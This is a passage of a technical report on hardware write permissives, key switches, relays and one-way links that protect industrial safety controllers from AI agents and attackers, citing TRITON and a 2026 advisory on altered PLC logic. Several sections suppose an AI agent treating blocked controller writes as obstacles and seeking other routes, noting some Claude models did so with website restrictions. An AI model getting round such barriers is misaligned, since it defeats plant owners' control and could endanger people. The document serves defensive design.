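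Lack of attention probably matters as much. According to Dragos, automation engineers understood the switch, but before 2017 the staff who ran the plants mostly didn't know or consider its position. A key left in PROGRAM causes no trouble that would draw attention to it, since the Tricon runs its program as usual and the next engineer's job is slightly easier.

Schneider Electric's standard documentation, as ICS-CERT summarises it, already told owners never to leave a controller in PROGRAM and to set up an alarm on the operators' screens for whenever a key is in that position. The public accounts don't establish whether the refinery had such an alarm. If it did, the operators must have ignored it or grown used to it, because the attackers found keys in PROGRAM on two occasions weeks apart.

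None of these writers gives a figure for how often keys are out of RUN, and there seems to be no published survey or audit. Dark Reading could not establish how many of the refinery's Tricons were in program mode. A single plant that attackers managed to enter is also a poor guide to other plants. The words "often" and "routinely" reflect the impressions of experienced people, some of whom sell products that monitor controllers.

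In its 2022 notice, the FBI recommended that plants use formal change procedures for key positions and regularly audit the physical keys. The audit takes little effort, since somebody can walk round the cabinets with a list. If a few large operators published their results, owners could judge how much protection the switches give in practice.

### The 2026 warning

*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) is a joint advisory from the FBI, CISA and five other US agencies, published on 7 April and updated on 22 July. It appears to describe the campaign that MITRE attributes to CyberAv3ngers, in which attackers used the controller makers' own programming software. The agencies say only that the group is affiliated with Iran.

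The attackers ran the software on rented servers and connected to controllers that owners had left open to the internet. They copied the controllers' projects and altered or deleted parts of the logic. At one US site, they downloaded a project that kept the logic for equipment further downstream but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a system could become unsafe without alerting its operators. The advisory doesn't mention stolen credentials and stresses that the campaign involved no new vulnerability.

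Among the immediate steps, the agencies tell owners to put the physical mode switch in the run position "to prevent remote modification". Owners should use program or remote only during an update and turn the switch back as soon as they finish. MITRE's advice is looser and allows the remote position during normal operation. For controllers whose mode is set in software, the agencies recommend turning on programming protection in the configuration software, such as Siemens' TIA Portal, but this protection is only a software permission.

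The July update added a warning that owners should review the program before they turn the switch to RUN, because RUN locks in whatever the controller has loaded. Suppose an attacker deleted the tank's 80 per cent alarm while the Logix switch was in REM. A technician who had read only the April version might immediately turn the switch to RUN. The controller would then block further edits, including the one needed to restore the alarm, leaving the tank without one.

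The agencies don't report the positions of the victims' switches, but they did find altered copies of a type of reusable code module that Rockwell Automation's controllers use. A Logix controller refuses edits and downloads when its switch is in RUN, so the switches at those sites were probably in another position. The campaign supports the advice but doesn't show how well it works, since nobody has counted the attackers' attempts that failed because a switch was in RUN.

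### An agent that starts at the workstation

The 2017 attackers needed stolen credentials and weeks of work to reach and understand an engineering workstation. An AI agent that helps the plant's engineers already has valid access to one. If the agent tried to download a faulty program to a controller in RUN mode, the controller would block it just as it would block an intruder's, even if the owner hadn't foreseen that particular mistake.

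That makes the switch unusual among the measures in the 2026 advisory, many of which are meant to keep outsiders out. Taking controllers off the public internet would have cut off the direct route those attackers used, and firewalls and multifactor authentication for outside connections would have made other routes harder. An agent on an approved workstation inside the plant is already past these defenses.

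An agent with valid access could be harder to notice than the 2017 attackers. Their malware had bugs that set off the Tricon's fault detection, which shut the plant down. An agent that used TriStation correctly would send a well-formed program, and the Tricon would run it without detecting a fault, even if the new logic never tripped the plant in a dangerous condition. The refinery's two shutdowns were expensive but showed that something was wrong, and a badly edited trip might give no such warning.

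The attackers also looked for controllers in PROGRAM. An agent doing ordinary work has no reason to do that, but it could come across them by accident. If an engineer asked it to apply one correction to ten controllers, and two had keys out of RUN, the download would succeed on those two and fail on the other eight, leaving the plant running two versions of its logic. An agent that treated the eight refusals as an obstacle, as some Claude models did with restrictions on websites, might then look for another way to write to those controllers.

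The intruders risked being discovered by staff each week they spent in the refinery's network. An AI agent has permission to be there, so nobody is trying to find it, and it may be active whenever an engineer forgets to turn a controller's key back from program mode.

In other ways, an agent is easier to deal with than the 2017 attackers were. The owner can give it a narrower account, keep a record of its commands and switch it off. The attackers disguised their tool as Triconex log-analysis software, whereas Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four break-ins it assessed. An agent that makes an honest mistake is also unlikely to replace a safety controller's firmware. The weakness that let TRITON survive a turn of the key therefore matters most if someone directs an agent to attack, or if a very capable agent treats the key as an obstacle to its task.

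## Safety-rated permissives for program changes

At the refinery that TRITON's operators attacked, the controller would accept a new program if its key switch was in PROGRAM, regardless of what the plant was doing or how long ago someone had turned the key. A permissive can add further conditions. For example, it might allow writes only while the tank's supply is shut off, and only for half an hour. If engineers design and assess the permissive to a functional safety standard, they can also estimate how often it will fail to block a write.

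### Permissives, trips and alarms

A permissive holds back an action, such as starting a motor or opening a valve, until certain conditions are true. It does not act on the plant itself. A trip forces equipment into a set state, as the tank's trip does when it shuts the upstream valve at 90 per cent. An alarm only informs people, so that an operator can respond before the safety system has to act (International Society of Automation [ISA], 2018). On the tank, the operator has the time it takes the level to rise from 80 to 90 per cent.

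One device can be both a permissive and a trip. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the interlock on a movable guard must prevent dangerous functions from starting until the guard is closed (a permissive) and give a stop command if the guard opens (a trip).

Many permissives exist only in software. OPC Foundation's *Interlocks* describes permissives in subsea equipment that block an unwanted command or only warn against it, and that some operators can override, depending on their access level. An AI agent working in such an operator's session could presumably override them too.

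### A write permissive for the tank

If the owner wants to protect the program in the safety controller that runs the tank's trip, the permissive could be a small relay circuit in the same locked cabinet.

A safety-rated permissive starts with a key switch that has two separate contacts, each supplying current to its own relay. In this two-channel design, the relays' main contacts are in series, so a write gets through only if both are closed. If one relay sticks closed, the other still blocks the write.

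Each relay also has an extra contact, mechanically linked to the main one, that closes only when the main contact has opened. The designer wires the extra contacts into the circuit that starts a write window. If a main contact welds shut, its extra contact stays open, and nobody can start another window until a technician replaces the relay.

A position switch on the upstream valve also cuts the current to both relays unless the valve is fully shut. No liquid can enter the tank while an engineer changes the program, so a mistake in the new logic can't overfill it. The switch signal needs its own wire to the relays, because if it came from a variable in the level controller, an agent could write "shut" to that variable.

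Plants that can't stop for every change could instead use a keyed bypass as the condition, so that the trip is formally out of service before anyone edits it. Diablo Canyon's out-of-service switch played a similar role for value writes. While the trip is bypassed, someone has to watch the level and be ready to shut the valve by hand. The first edition of IEC 61511, the process industry's main standard for safety instrumented systems, requires a key lock or password on bypass switches and says that bypasses should leave alarms and manual shutdown working (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2003).

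A timer limits the window to 30 minutes after the engineer turns the key. The relays then open, and the engineer has to turn the key back and then forward again to get more time. A forgotten key would expose the controller for half an hour instead of weeks. The limit has to be longer than the slowest download, because an interrupted download could leave the controller without a complete program.

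The relays need current to hold their main contacts closed. If the power fails or a coil wire breaks, springs open the contacts and block all writes. When the power returns, someone has to turn the key again. Lundteigen describes the same arrangement in emergency stop buttons, where losing the signal stops the machine.

The whole circuit is a longer version of the AND gate:

*W* = *K* × *V* × *T* × *P*

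*K* is 1 if the key is in the write position, *V* is 1 if the valve is shut, *T* is 1 if the timer is running and *P* is 1 if there is power. Writes are possible only if *W* is 1, and *W* is 0 if any of these four values is 0.

Some faults would still weaken this simple version:

| Fault | Effect on writes |
|---|---|
| Power fails or a coil wire breaks | Blocked |
| One relay's main contact welds shut | The other relay still blocks them, and no new window can start |
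| One of the key's two contacts sticks closed | The other still blocks them, but the fault may stay hidden until a test |
| The timer sticks | The window stays open until someone turns the key back or the valve opens |
| The valve's position switch sticks at "shut" | A window can open while the tank is filling |

The designer could double the timer and the position switch as well, at the cost of more wiring and more parts to test.

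The permissive is an interrupting interlock only if the relays' contacts open the data line. If the contacts feed an input on the safety controller instead, any assessment has to include the controller's firmware.

### What a safety rating measures

Engineers in the process industries express a safety rating as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. Machine builders often use the performance levels in ISO 13849-1, which run from a to e. Both groups first have to define what counts as a dangerous failure.

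The tank's trip fails dangerously if it leaves the valve open at 90 per cent, and the write permissive does so if it allows a write it should block. Refusing an authorised write counts as a safe failure, although it could delay an urgent correction. IEC 61511 doesn't set a SIL for blocking program changes, so a plant that wants one for its permissive has to choose it.

Some dangerous failures stay hidden until a test. Suppose a single channel suffers them at a constant rate *λ* of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one in 570 years. Just after a successful test, the probability that the channel has failed is practically zero. It then rises steadily and reaches about *λT* just before the next test, where *T* is the time between tests. The average is half of that:

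average probability of failure ≈ *λT* ÷ 2

A year has 8,760 hours, so yearly testing gives 2 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.0009. Testing every ten years gives about 0.009, which puts the same hardware in a different band.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Single channel in the example |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Tested every ten years |
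| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Tested every year |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | |

The Department of Standards Malaysia's *Functional safety* (2011), an adaptation of the guidance to the first edition of IEC 61511, sets three conditions for a component to earn the rating. The component must be reliable enough to meet the target, have an architecture that tolerates enough faults, and have a low likelihood of systematic faults, such as design errors.

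The single channel meets the SIL 3 target with yearly testing but would normally fail the architectural requirements, because a SIL 3 function generally has to keep working after one dangerous fault. It could also contain a systematic fault, which the formula does not cover. If an electrician connected the wrong contact, the permissive would let every write through from the first day, however reliable the relay was.

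If a second channel were added and the two failed independently, the average probability that both had failed would be (*λT*)² ÷ 3, or about one in a million with yearly testing. But the channels share a cabinet, a maker and probably a maintenance technician. If 5 per cent of failures affected both channels, the probability would be about 45 in a million, mostly from those shared failures. That is in the SIL 4 band, but this calculation alone does not justify giving a key switch and two relays that rating.

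The formula also assumes that the test finds every hidden failure, so the technician has to test each channel separately. If the technician only locks the key and attempts a download, one working channel will block the download even if the other has failed.

Performance levels depend on similar factors. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) lists the circuit's structure, the reliability of its components, how well it detects its own faults, its software, and measures against shared and systematic failures. The report describes the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, which a new edition replaced in 2023.

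### An adversary that can choose its moment

The main objection to relying on a safety rating is that it covers faults and design errors, but not an adversary who looks for a weakness and waits for the right moment. Control Global's *Secure the SIS* (2017) points out that a cyber attack isn't random and that engineers don't have enough information to work out how likely a particular attack is.

The standards set the same limit. According to IEC (2026), the third edition of IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, has no requirements of its own for "malevolent action" beyond the hazard and risk analysis. It refers readers to IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems. IEC (2021) also leaves specific security measures out of IEC 62061, a functional safety standard for machinery.

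The objection also affects the calculation. The average of 0.0009 is the chance that the channel is in a failed state at a randomly chosen moment. But an agent that retried a blocked download every hour would get through within an hour of the channel failing. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such failure is about 1.7 per cent. Yearly testing limits how long a fault lasts but does not change that chance.

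IEC 61511 measures functions that face constant demands differently, by their rate of dangerous failures per hour. A rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour falls in the SIL 2 band, however often the plant tests the function. This is probably the fairer measure for a permissive that has to block a persistent agent.

Safety engineers now have to consider deliberate attacks separately. The second edition of IEC 61511-1, *Functional safety* (2016), added a requirement for a security risk assessment. *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* quotes the accompanying rule that the design must provide "the necessary resilience against the identified security risks", but argues that the three documents the standard cites for help total 479 pages and lack concise guidance.

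The safety consultancy Kenexis recommends a more practical method. Plant staff check whether someone could cause each step of the accident scenarios in the existing hazard study over a network. On the tank, an attacker could raise the setpoint, change the alarm limit and rewrite the trip, so the whole scenario is possible remotely. The plant then has to stop the scenario with a safeguard that an attacker can't hack, such as a purely electrical safety function, or apply a higher security level from IEC 62443.

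A float switch wired directly to the upstream valve would break the chain completely. The write permissive provides less protection, because if it blocks only program writes, it leaves the trip level writable.

The relays have no program, memory or network address, so an agent at the workstation can't send a message that welds a contact. Their failures remain random even if an adversary acts deliberately, so the 1.7 per cent figure is still meaningful. Lundteigen gives the growing threat of cyber attacks as one reason for combining hardware and software logic in the most critical safety functions.

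This reply applies only to simple relays. Some safety relays can be configured from a computer, so they have the same weakness as an AND gate in a programmable chip, whatever their safety rating.

The plant condition also adds little protection against an agent that can create that condition itself. An agent could raise the tank's setpoint far enough to cause a trip, which would shut the upstream valve and so meet the condition for writing, though the agent would still need someone to turn the key. The condition does protect people from an ill-timed change.

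### What IEC 61511 asks of write access

The second edition of IEC 61511 is still current. In February 2026, IEC (2026) included the 2016 text, with a 2017 amendment, in its set of documents for the standard. The third edition of IEC 61508 isn't out yet. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

Ed Marszal, president of Kenexis and a contributor since 1994 to the US committee that works on these standards, explained the rules on engineering access in the company's podcast in December 2025. Under the standard, a failure of the engineering workstation must not harm the safety functions, which may mean disconnecting the workstation during normal operation. Marszal says this surprises many users of general-purpose controllers and "gets disregarded all the time".

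Whether a plant has to unplug the workstation depends largely on the controller's safety manual. Marszal says many manuals for SIL 3 controllers allow a permanent connection, but those for several well-known SIL 2 controllers forbid it while the process is running. For those SIL 2 controllers, the standard already leads to a physical barrier against an agent on the workstation, provided the plant follows the manual.

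The engineering workstation's functions, including adding, changing or deleting the program, need security protection. The workstation must also not serve as the operators' screen. Marszal once saw this rule broken at a small batch plant, where operators moved from one production step to the next by forcing a contact in the program. An agent that ran a process from the workstation would probably break it too.

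The clause on write access allows plants to enable or disable it only through a configuration management process, using the engineering interface, with documentation and security measures such as authentication. Marszal gives a controller's run/program switch as an example of such control but doesn't think the clause requires one. Read literally, the clause even allows a plant to enable writes from the same workstation where an agent may be working. A relay permissive would therefore go beyond the standard's minimum.

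Marszal also recommends thorough testing after a download, since only a test can show that the transfer didn't introduce a fault. In theory that means testing every function, not just the changed lines, which is difficult on a controller with hundreds of inputs and outputs. More sophisticated companies try the program on a spare controller first. On the tank, the upstream valve should stay shut until the engineer has checked the trip, even if the write window has closed.

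The 2003 edition also requires smart sensors to have write protection against accidental remote changes, unless a safety review allows otherwise. Forcing an input or output while the safety system is in service requires procedures and access security, and the system must announce the force or raise an alarm. For some general-purpose controllers in SIL 2 functions, an assessor must also confirm that the system "does not use artificial intelligence". That rule covers only the controller itself, so an agent that wrote the controller's program from a workstation wouldn't break it.

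### Mode selection and enabling devices on machines

The tank is part of a process plant, but many controllers run robots, presses and packaging lines. New machines in the European Union will have to meet the Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

If a machine has modes that need different protective measures, the Regulation requires a selector that can be locked in each position. Each position must correspond to a single mode. However, the manufacturer may replace the selector with another method that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator. A password would probably qualify, so the Regulation doesn't guarantee a physical switch. The selector also governs how the machine operates and doesn't necessarily control who may change its program.

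The rules are stricter if someone has to work with a guard open. The selector must then disable all other modes and allow dangerous movements only under reduced risk and only through controls that require "sustained action". Enabling devices work on this principle, though the Regulation doesn't use the term. On many robots, the enabling device is a grip switch that the technician holds in its middle position, and the robot stops if they let go or squeeze too hard.

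An enabling switch could replace the key in a write permissive. An engineer would hold it down during a download, and letting go would immediately disconnect the write path. This would suit a transfer that takes a few seconds, and nobody could accidentally leave the switch in the write position. It would be impractical for an hour of online edits, and people would soon tape it down.

Unlike the functional safety standards, the Regulation deals with adversaries directly. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could lead to a hazardous situation. Hardware that gives access to safety-critical software needs protection against accidental and intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention, legitimate or not. A write permissive on a new machine would therefore probably need to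 log interventions as well as block writes.

Manufacturers still lack a finished standard for these requirements. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a European draft on protection against corruption, completed its public enquiry in February 2026. According to IBF Solutions, industry representatives asked for the corruption requirements and some control-system requirements to start in December 2027 because the standard is late. The Regulation's start date was still January 2027 according to EUROGIP's August account.

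## Relays, cables and one-way links that break the write path

The tank's relay permissive breaks the write path in the data line, but a plant can also break it elsewhere. The location affects what happens in a power failure and whether people outside can still see the plant's data. The table has two entries for the remote-access gateway, which lets people connect from outside the plant, because its key can work in two ways.

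| Device | What it opens | If its power fails | Firmware takes part in the blocking? | Monitoring survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplugged programming cable | Every wire to the controller's programming port | Stays disconnected | No | Only over another link |
| Relay in the data line | The data wires | Springs disconnect the wires | No | Only over another link |
| Relay in the power feed of the engineering network switch | The network switch's supply | The network switch is off and carries nothing | No | Only for equipment that doesn't use that network switch |
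| Key contact in a remote-access gateway's plant-side cable | The cable | A dead gateway carries nothing | No | Yes inside the plant, but not through the gateway |
| Key contact that the gateway's firmware reads | Nothing | A dead gateway carries nothing, but firmware decides what happens on restart | Yes | Depends on the firmware |
| One-way optical link | Nothing, because it has no inward path | Carries nothing | No | Yes, outwards |

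### Cables and relays

An unplugged cable is the simplest of these barriers, but someone has to unplug it after every job. In *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, Hoag (2014), an engineer at Invensys, says that to change the program in one of Diablo Canyon's Tricons, a person would have to compile a new program, physically connect a PC, download the program and start it. He adds that plant rules should prohibit the connection while the system is operating. Yet Patterson told the NRC's advisers in 2016 that the maintenance workstations were always attached. Unless Hoag meant a different computer, the step of connecting a PC was already done.

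A relay in the data line disconnects the cable automatically when someone turns a key or a timer runs out. The relay should break both wires of every pair so that no usable signal gets through.

A relay in the power feed of a network switch is easier to fit than one in a data cable, because it doesn't have to carry fast data signals and can cut off several controllers at once. But some network switches have a second power supply, which the relay must also cut, and some in-line network devices connect their two sides when they lose power so that traffic can continue. The designer must make sure that neither feature keeps the write path open. The network switch also needs time to start before an engineer can use it, and its startup current surge makes the relay more likely to weld shut than one that carries only data.

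### Why cutting a link also stops the readings

Suppose the agent's computer reads the tank's level over the cable that engineers use for programming. In many industrial protocols, the controller sends the level only after the computer requests it. The request travels in the same direction as a write, so a relay that blocks writes also blocks requests, and the readings stop.

Cutting only the wires that lead to the controller wouldn't leave a working read-only link for the many protocols that run over TCP, the usual method for reliable delivery on networks. TCP requires the two computers to exchange three messages before any data flows, and the receiver then acknowledges what arrives. If the acknowledgements stop, the sender repeats its data at longer and longer intervals and eventually gives up. On gigabit Ethernet, a relay can't separate the two directions, because every pair of wires carries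 both at once.

Interrupting a link can also disturb the process. NIST warns that a loss of network communications could trigger a plant's fail-safe responses, and advises owners to define to what extent equipment can keep operating without the network. If the level controller got its setpoint over the link, opening the relay might stop the tank's operation. The relay therefore belongs in a link that only engineers use, and the readings need a separate link.

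### How a one-way link keeps data flowing

An ordinary fibre-optic connection has a transmitter and a receiver at each end. A one-way link, or data diode, has only a transmitter at the plant end and only a receiver at the other. Owl Cyber Defense's *What is a Data Diode & How Do Data Diodes Work?* describes such a pair of modules. Replacing the software at both ends wouldn't create a return path, because the receiving end has no transmitter.

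A collector computer inside the plant requests readings from the controller in the usual way and sends copies across the link. A server outside receives them and answers requests from other computers. The collector can't wait for acknowledgements, so it sends every reading at a fixed interval, whether or not the value has changed. The NRC's 2009 guidance calls for the same regular transmission in communication for safety functions. It also says that the processor running a safety function should not perform handshaking, the exchange of messages that sets up or confirms a transfer.

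If a message goes missing, the next one replaces it. If the link sends one message a second and loses one in 1,000 at random, three in a row would go missing about once in a billion seconds, or 32 years. A dirty connector or a broken fibre would cause much longer gaps, so the server should raise an alarm when messages stop.

The main official guidance on one-way links is *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) produced with agencies from six other countries and published in January 2026. It recommends outbound-only traffic wherever possible. The simplest version combines a protocol that needs no acknowledgements with network rules set in software. For high-risk plants, the NCSC suggests hardware such as a data diode, and notes that misconfiguring a device cannot accidentally restore two-way traffic through it.

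The NCSC also stresses that a diode guarantees only the direction of the data. If the tank's sensor wrongly reads 60 per cent, the link will deliver that wrong figure to the agent. The diode also has to point the right way, because one that points into a network can keep that network's secrets from leaking out but does not stop writes from coming in.

On the tank, adding a second diode so that an agent could send setpoints back would recreate the two-way link, and software would again decide which messages reached the controller. The NCSC calls a diode in each direction an "anti-pattern", or a design to avoid, when software on the trusted side handles untrusted content.

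### Where the agent has to be

A one-way link protects controllers only from systems on the other side of it. NIST presents these links as an alternative to firewalls and gives the example of a gateway between the local control level, which includes the operators' screens, and the site-wide systems above it. That gateway might keep an incident in the site-wide or business systems from reaching the controllers. It would not stop an agent on an engineering workstation below the gateway from reaching them.

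The AI guidance from CISA and its partners recommends pushing data out of the plant to an AI system so the system doesn't need lasting access to the plant's network. For data going to a business network, it recommends one-way transfers and a staging area that the owner audits. In its examples, language models are mostly on business networks, possibly working with exported data.

This arrangement suits an agent that gives advice, but not the Siemens and CODESYS assistants, which work inside the programming software. If that software runs on a workstation with a cable to the controller, the plant also needs to install a relay or unplug the cable.

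There is less public evidence about installations than about designs. *Situational Awareness For Electric Utilities* (McCarthy, Alexander and colleagues, 2019) describes an example system for power companies, and NIST's parts list for it includes a one-way gateway and a separate product called Secure Bypass. A utility that buys a bypass for its one-way gateway should find out what opens it, since the protection is only as good as that mechanism. The ALS's outbound-only ports at Diablo Canyon are an approved design, but their installation is unconfirmed.

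Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* reports that sites with isolation requirements use the company's one-way gateways to keep critical data moving in emergencies. Waterfall sells the gateways and gives no figures for this use, but the NCSC independently describes it too. During an attack on the business network, a plant could disconnect everything except the one-way link, so people outside could still see the tank's level.

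### Remote access that needs a key

Equipment makers often support their products remotely, and their support engineers may now work with AI agents. Remote support needs messages in both directions, so a one-way link can't carry it.

The NCSC recommends just-in-time access, in which the plant enables a connection only when someone needs it. Outsiders connect to an intermediate system in a separate part of the network, which relays the session. The plant's own equipment starts the connection outwards. The NCSC does not specify a mechanism, and software could do all of this. It suggests that critical security controls or obsolete systems may sometimes need to be administered only through local physical access.

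A key-operated contact in the cable between the gateway and the plant prevents outsiders from starting a remote session until someone on site turns the key. The operator can first ask the maker what the work is for and which controller it affects. A timer can then disconnect the cable after, say, two hours, even if the support engineer has forgotten to log out.

If the key contact only feeds a signal to the gateway, the interlock is a position-reading one. Waterfall sells what it calls hardware-enforced remote access and says sensitive sites use it routinely. A buyer should still ask where the key contact sits in the circuit, because the term "hardware-enforced" doesn't specify it.

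Even the better version has two limits. While the key is on, anyone who can use the gateway has whatever access the session allows, so the intermediate system still needs strong logins. The key also has no effect on an agent already running on a workstation inside the plant.

### A design for the tank

In this design, the agent can see what the tank is doing but has no electrical path to the safety controller. It has four parts:

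- The agent runs on an office computer and reads from the server on the outer side of a one-way link.
- The collector reads the level controller over the plant network. From the safety system it receives only wired signals: a copy of the trip sensor's reading and a contact that shows whether the trip has acted.
- The engineering workstation stands beside the control cabinet and has no network connection. Its cable to the safety controller passes through the two relays of the earlier permissive, with the same key, valve and timer conditions.
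- The collector also reads the status contact on each relay, so people outside can see whether the programming port is connected.

The level controller is harder to protect. It needs a permanent network connection for the operators' screen and the collector, and a controller may also accept programs over that connection. Relays that cut only its programming port might leave this route open, so its mode selector should stay in RUN.

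A normal change begins when the plant fits a larger pump that can raise the tank level by half a percentage point a second. The upstream valve takes four seconds to close, so when the trip acts at 90 per cent, the level reaches 92. The agent notices this in the data and recommends a trip level of 88, which would keep the peak at 90. The trip level is a constant in the safety program, so changing it requires writing to the program.

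1. The agent drafts the new program. An engineer reviews it, tries it on a spare controller and carries the file to the workstation on a drive reserved for this purpose.
2. The operators shut the upstream valve. The engineer collects the key and turns it, and the relays connect the programming port.
3. The engineer downloads the program and checks that its checksum matches the tested version.
4. After ten minutes the engineer turns the key back. Both relays open, and their status contacts confirm it.
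5. The engineer feeds the safety controller a test signal of 88 per cent and checks that it orders the valve to shut. The operators then reopen the valve.

The agent receives the tank's readings throughout but can't add a last-minute correction. The relays don't check the file, so a mistake that gets past the review and the spare controller will reach the safety controller. Any other software on the workstation could write during the window, which is a good reason to keep agents off that computer.

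If the power fails during the download, the relays disconnect the port and the upstream valve stays shut. The safety controller may have an incomplete program, so the valve has to stay shut after the power returns until the engineer has started a new window, finished the download and tested the program.

The collector and the one-way link also stop unless they have backup power. The server should then mark its last reading as out of date, because the agent might otherwise treat an old figure of 60 per cent as the current level. If only the office loses power, the tank is unaffected, since the collector never waits for a reply.

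If one relay welds shut during the window, the other still disconnects the port. The welded relay's status contact shows the fault, and the collector passes it on.

If both relays welded shut, the port would stay connected with the key locked. This is unlikely with the small currents in a data line, and the two status contacts would show it within seconds, so someone could unplug the cable. Damaged wiring that bypassed the relays would also keep the port connected. The status contacts wouldn't show that, but a test with the key locked would.

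Hoag's analysis supports using separate status contacts. The self-tests in one of the Tricon's relay modules find the module's internal faults but not a faulty relay contact. Hoag also recommends switching any rarely changing input at least once every 24 months, because an input that always reads the same can be stuck without anyone knowing. The inputs that read the write relays' status contacts may not change for months between program changes, so the plant should include them in the relays' yearly test.

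### An inventory of other routes

The relays protect the safety controller only if no other connection can carry a write, so the owner needs a list of every possible route.

| Route | What to record | How to close or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Second network or serial port | What is plugged in, and whether the port accepts programs | Unplug it and fit a port lock |
| Memory-card or USB slot | Whether the controller can load a program from it | Block the slot and lock the cabinet |
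| Wireless module or radio link | Every radio, including any inside sensors | Remove it, or use a wired model |
| Expansion or communication module | Any network port of its own | Remove modules that the plant doesn't need |
| Neighbouring controller | What it can write | Replace the data link with wired signals |
| Operators' screen | Which values it can write, and whether it has programming software | Remove the programming software and limit values in the controller |
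| Computer that manages sensors | Which settings it can change | Set the sensors' write-protect switches |
| Data collector | Who updates it, and how | Allow updates only in person |
| Maker's remote access | Which equipment it reaches | Put a key contact in its plant-side cable |

Network diagrams aren't enough to find every write path to a controller. The NCSC says that an unsecured radio link may not appear on them, and that a purchased system may contain hidden or undocumented devices. Network scanning software could miss a port with nothing attached, and NIST warns that active scanning may disturb control equipment. Someone should therefore open the cabinets and compare the contents with the manufacturers' manuals.

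NIST also advises owners to disable unused ports, but this is usually done through a setting that new firmware could reverse. A port lock or a missing module doesn't depend on firmware. Backup connections need the same protection as the main ones. A backup programming cable without relays would defeat the tank's design.

The operators' screen is the hardest route to close, because a relay that blocked its writes would also stop operators from changing the setpoint. If an agent could use that screen, only the limit in the level controller's program and the independent trip would protect the tank.

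The inventory also goes out of date. NIST recommends updating it whenever someone adds, removes or changes a component, including during maintenance. If a technician replaced a broken communication module with a newer model that had built-in wireless, the safety controller could gain a route around both relays, and the relays' status contacts would still show the port as disconnected.

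## Physical keys, software locks and remote changes in the process industries

When a key switch or an unplugged cable blocks program changes, somebody has to go to the equipment before each one. Makers and owners of process controllers disagree about whether this is worth the trouble, and some makers now sell controllers with no front panel for a key switch.

### Emerson's key and lock

Emerson, a US maker of control systems, sells a safety system called DeltaV SIS. The program in its newer safety controller unlocks only when a key switch is turned and an engineer sends an unlock command from a workstation. Customers used to other makers' controllers asked why they needed both. In 2019 Sergio Diaz, a product marketing manager for the system, replied in *Security for Safety System Logic Solvers* that each method has weaknesses the other can cover.

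| | Key alone | Software lock alone | DeltaV with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone with a stolen password unlock it from elsewhere? | Yes, if the key is already in the write position | Yes | Only if someone on site has set the key to allow it |
| Can it lock itself again? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the system record who unlocked it? | No | Yes, by account | Yes, by account |
| Does it check that person's rights? | No | Yes | Yes |

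Diaz compares the lock with a key that has no added safeguards, which understates how well a key can work. The relay permissive on the tank closes the write window without software, an alarm can report a forgotten key, and a supervisor can record who borrowed it. But these safeguards need extra wiring or discipline, whereas Emerson's lock comes with the controller.

Diaz also suggests using two-factor login with the software lock to confirm that someone is present. In Emerson's version, the engineer inserts a smart card and types a PIN. This shows that a person was at the workstation when the session began, but an AI agent working in that session would have the engineer's rights without needing its own card. The physical key therefore provides most of the protection against such an agent.

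Emerson's *Defense-in-depth Approach Helps Prevent Unauthorized Changes in Safety Logic* (2022) explains how the key and the unlock command work together. The key is only a permissive, meaning that the controller accepts an unlock command only while the key is turned. Suppose the tank's trip runs on a DeltaV safety controller. An engineer turns the key, sends an unlock command with a 20-minute limit, and can then turn the key back immediately. The controller stays unlocked for the full 20 minutes, and during that time an agent on the workstation could download its own program. If the key has been turned back, the controller would refuse any later unlock command the agent sent under the engineer's account.

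This makes it harder to forget the key, but the key's position doesn't show whether the controller is locked. With the relay permissive, turning the key back disconnects the programming port at once. A DeltaV controller can remain unlocked with its key in the secure position, so its firmware must be doing the blocking, and the key is a position-reading interlock. Emerson's *DeltaV SIS and Cybersecurity* (2020) states that updating the firmware during operation requires someone to swap a circuit card by hand, so an attacker would have trouble replacing it by the official route.

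Besides protecting the program, the lock blocks overrides of the controller's inputs and outputs and stops the controller from passing on commands that would change the settings of smart sensors. Engineers can also extend the lock to individual values. If they did this with the tank's trip level, the agent couldn't raise it from 90 to 110 per cent until someone unlocked the controller with the key.

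Older DeltaV safety controllers have no key. Emerson sells a firewall for them that blocks unlock commands until someone presses a button on the firewall. A wired input can replace the button, which is convenient, but if a plant connected that input to a controller on the network, an agent might be able to activate it remotely.

Emerson argues for both steps but makes the physical one optional. The owner decides whether each controller requires the key, although nobody can turn that requirement off remotely. Another option requires up to five people to approve a piece of safety logic before anyone can download it, and any later edit cancels the approvals. An agent using one engineer's account couldn't supply the other approvals. But logic without an assigned safety integrity level needs no approval.

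### What it costs to turn a key

Marszal, who is otherwise strict about engineering access, states the operators' case best. On the Kenexis podcast, he asks what happens if a company has 100 controllers spread across an oil and gas field and an engineer has to drive an hour to reach one. In one field he knows, the natural gas contains 10 to 20 per cent hydrogen sulfide, which is immediately dangerous at 100 parts per million. Undiluted gas from a leak would contain 1,000 to 2,000 times that concentration. In his experience, companies increasingly worry more about sending people out than about a cyber attack.

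There seems to be no published figure for how much money keys cost an owner, but the driving time is easy to estimate. If each of the 100 controllers needed one change a year and each change took a separate trip, the driving would take 200 hours a year. The owner could save much of that time by making changes to neighbouring controllers on the same day, but some corrections would then have to wait for weeks.

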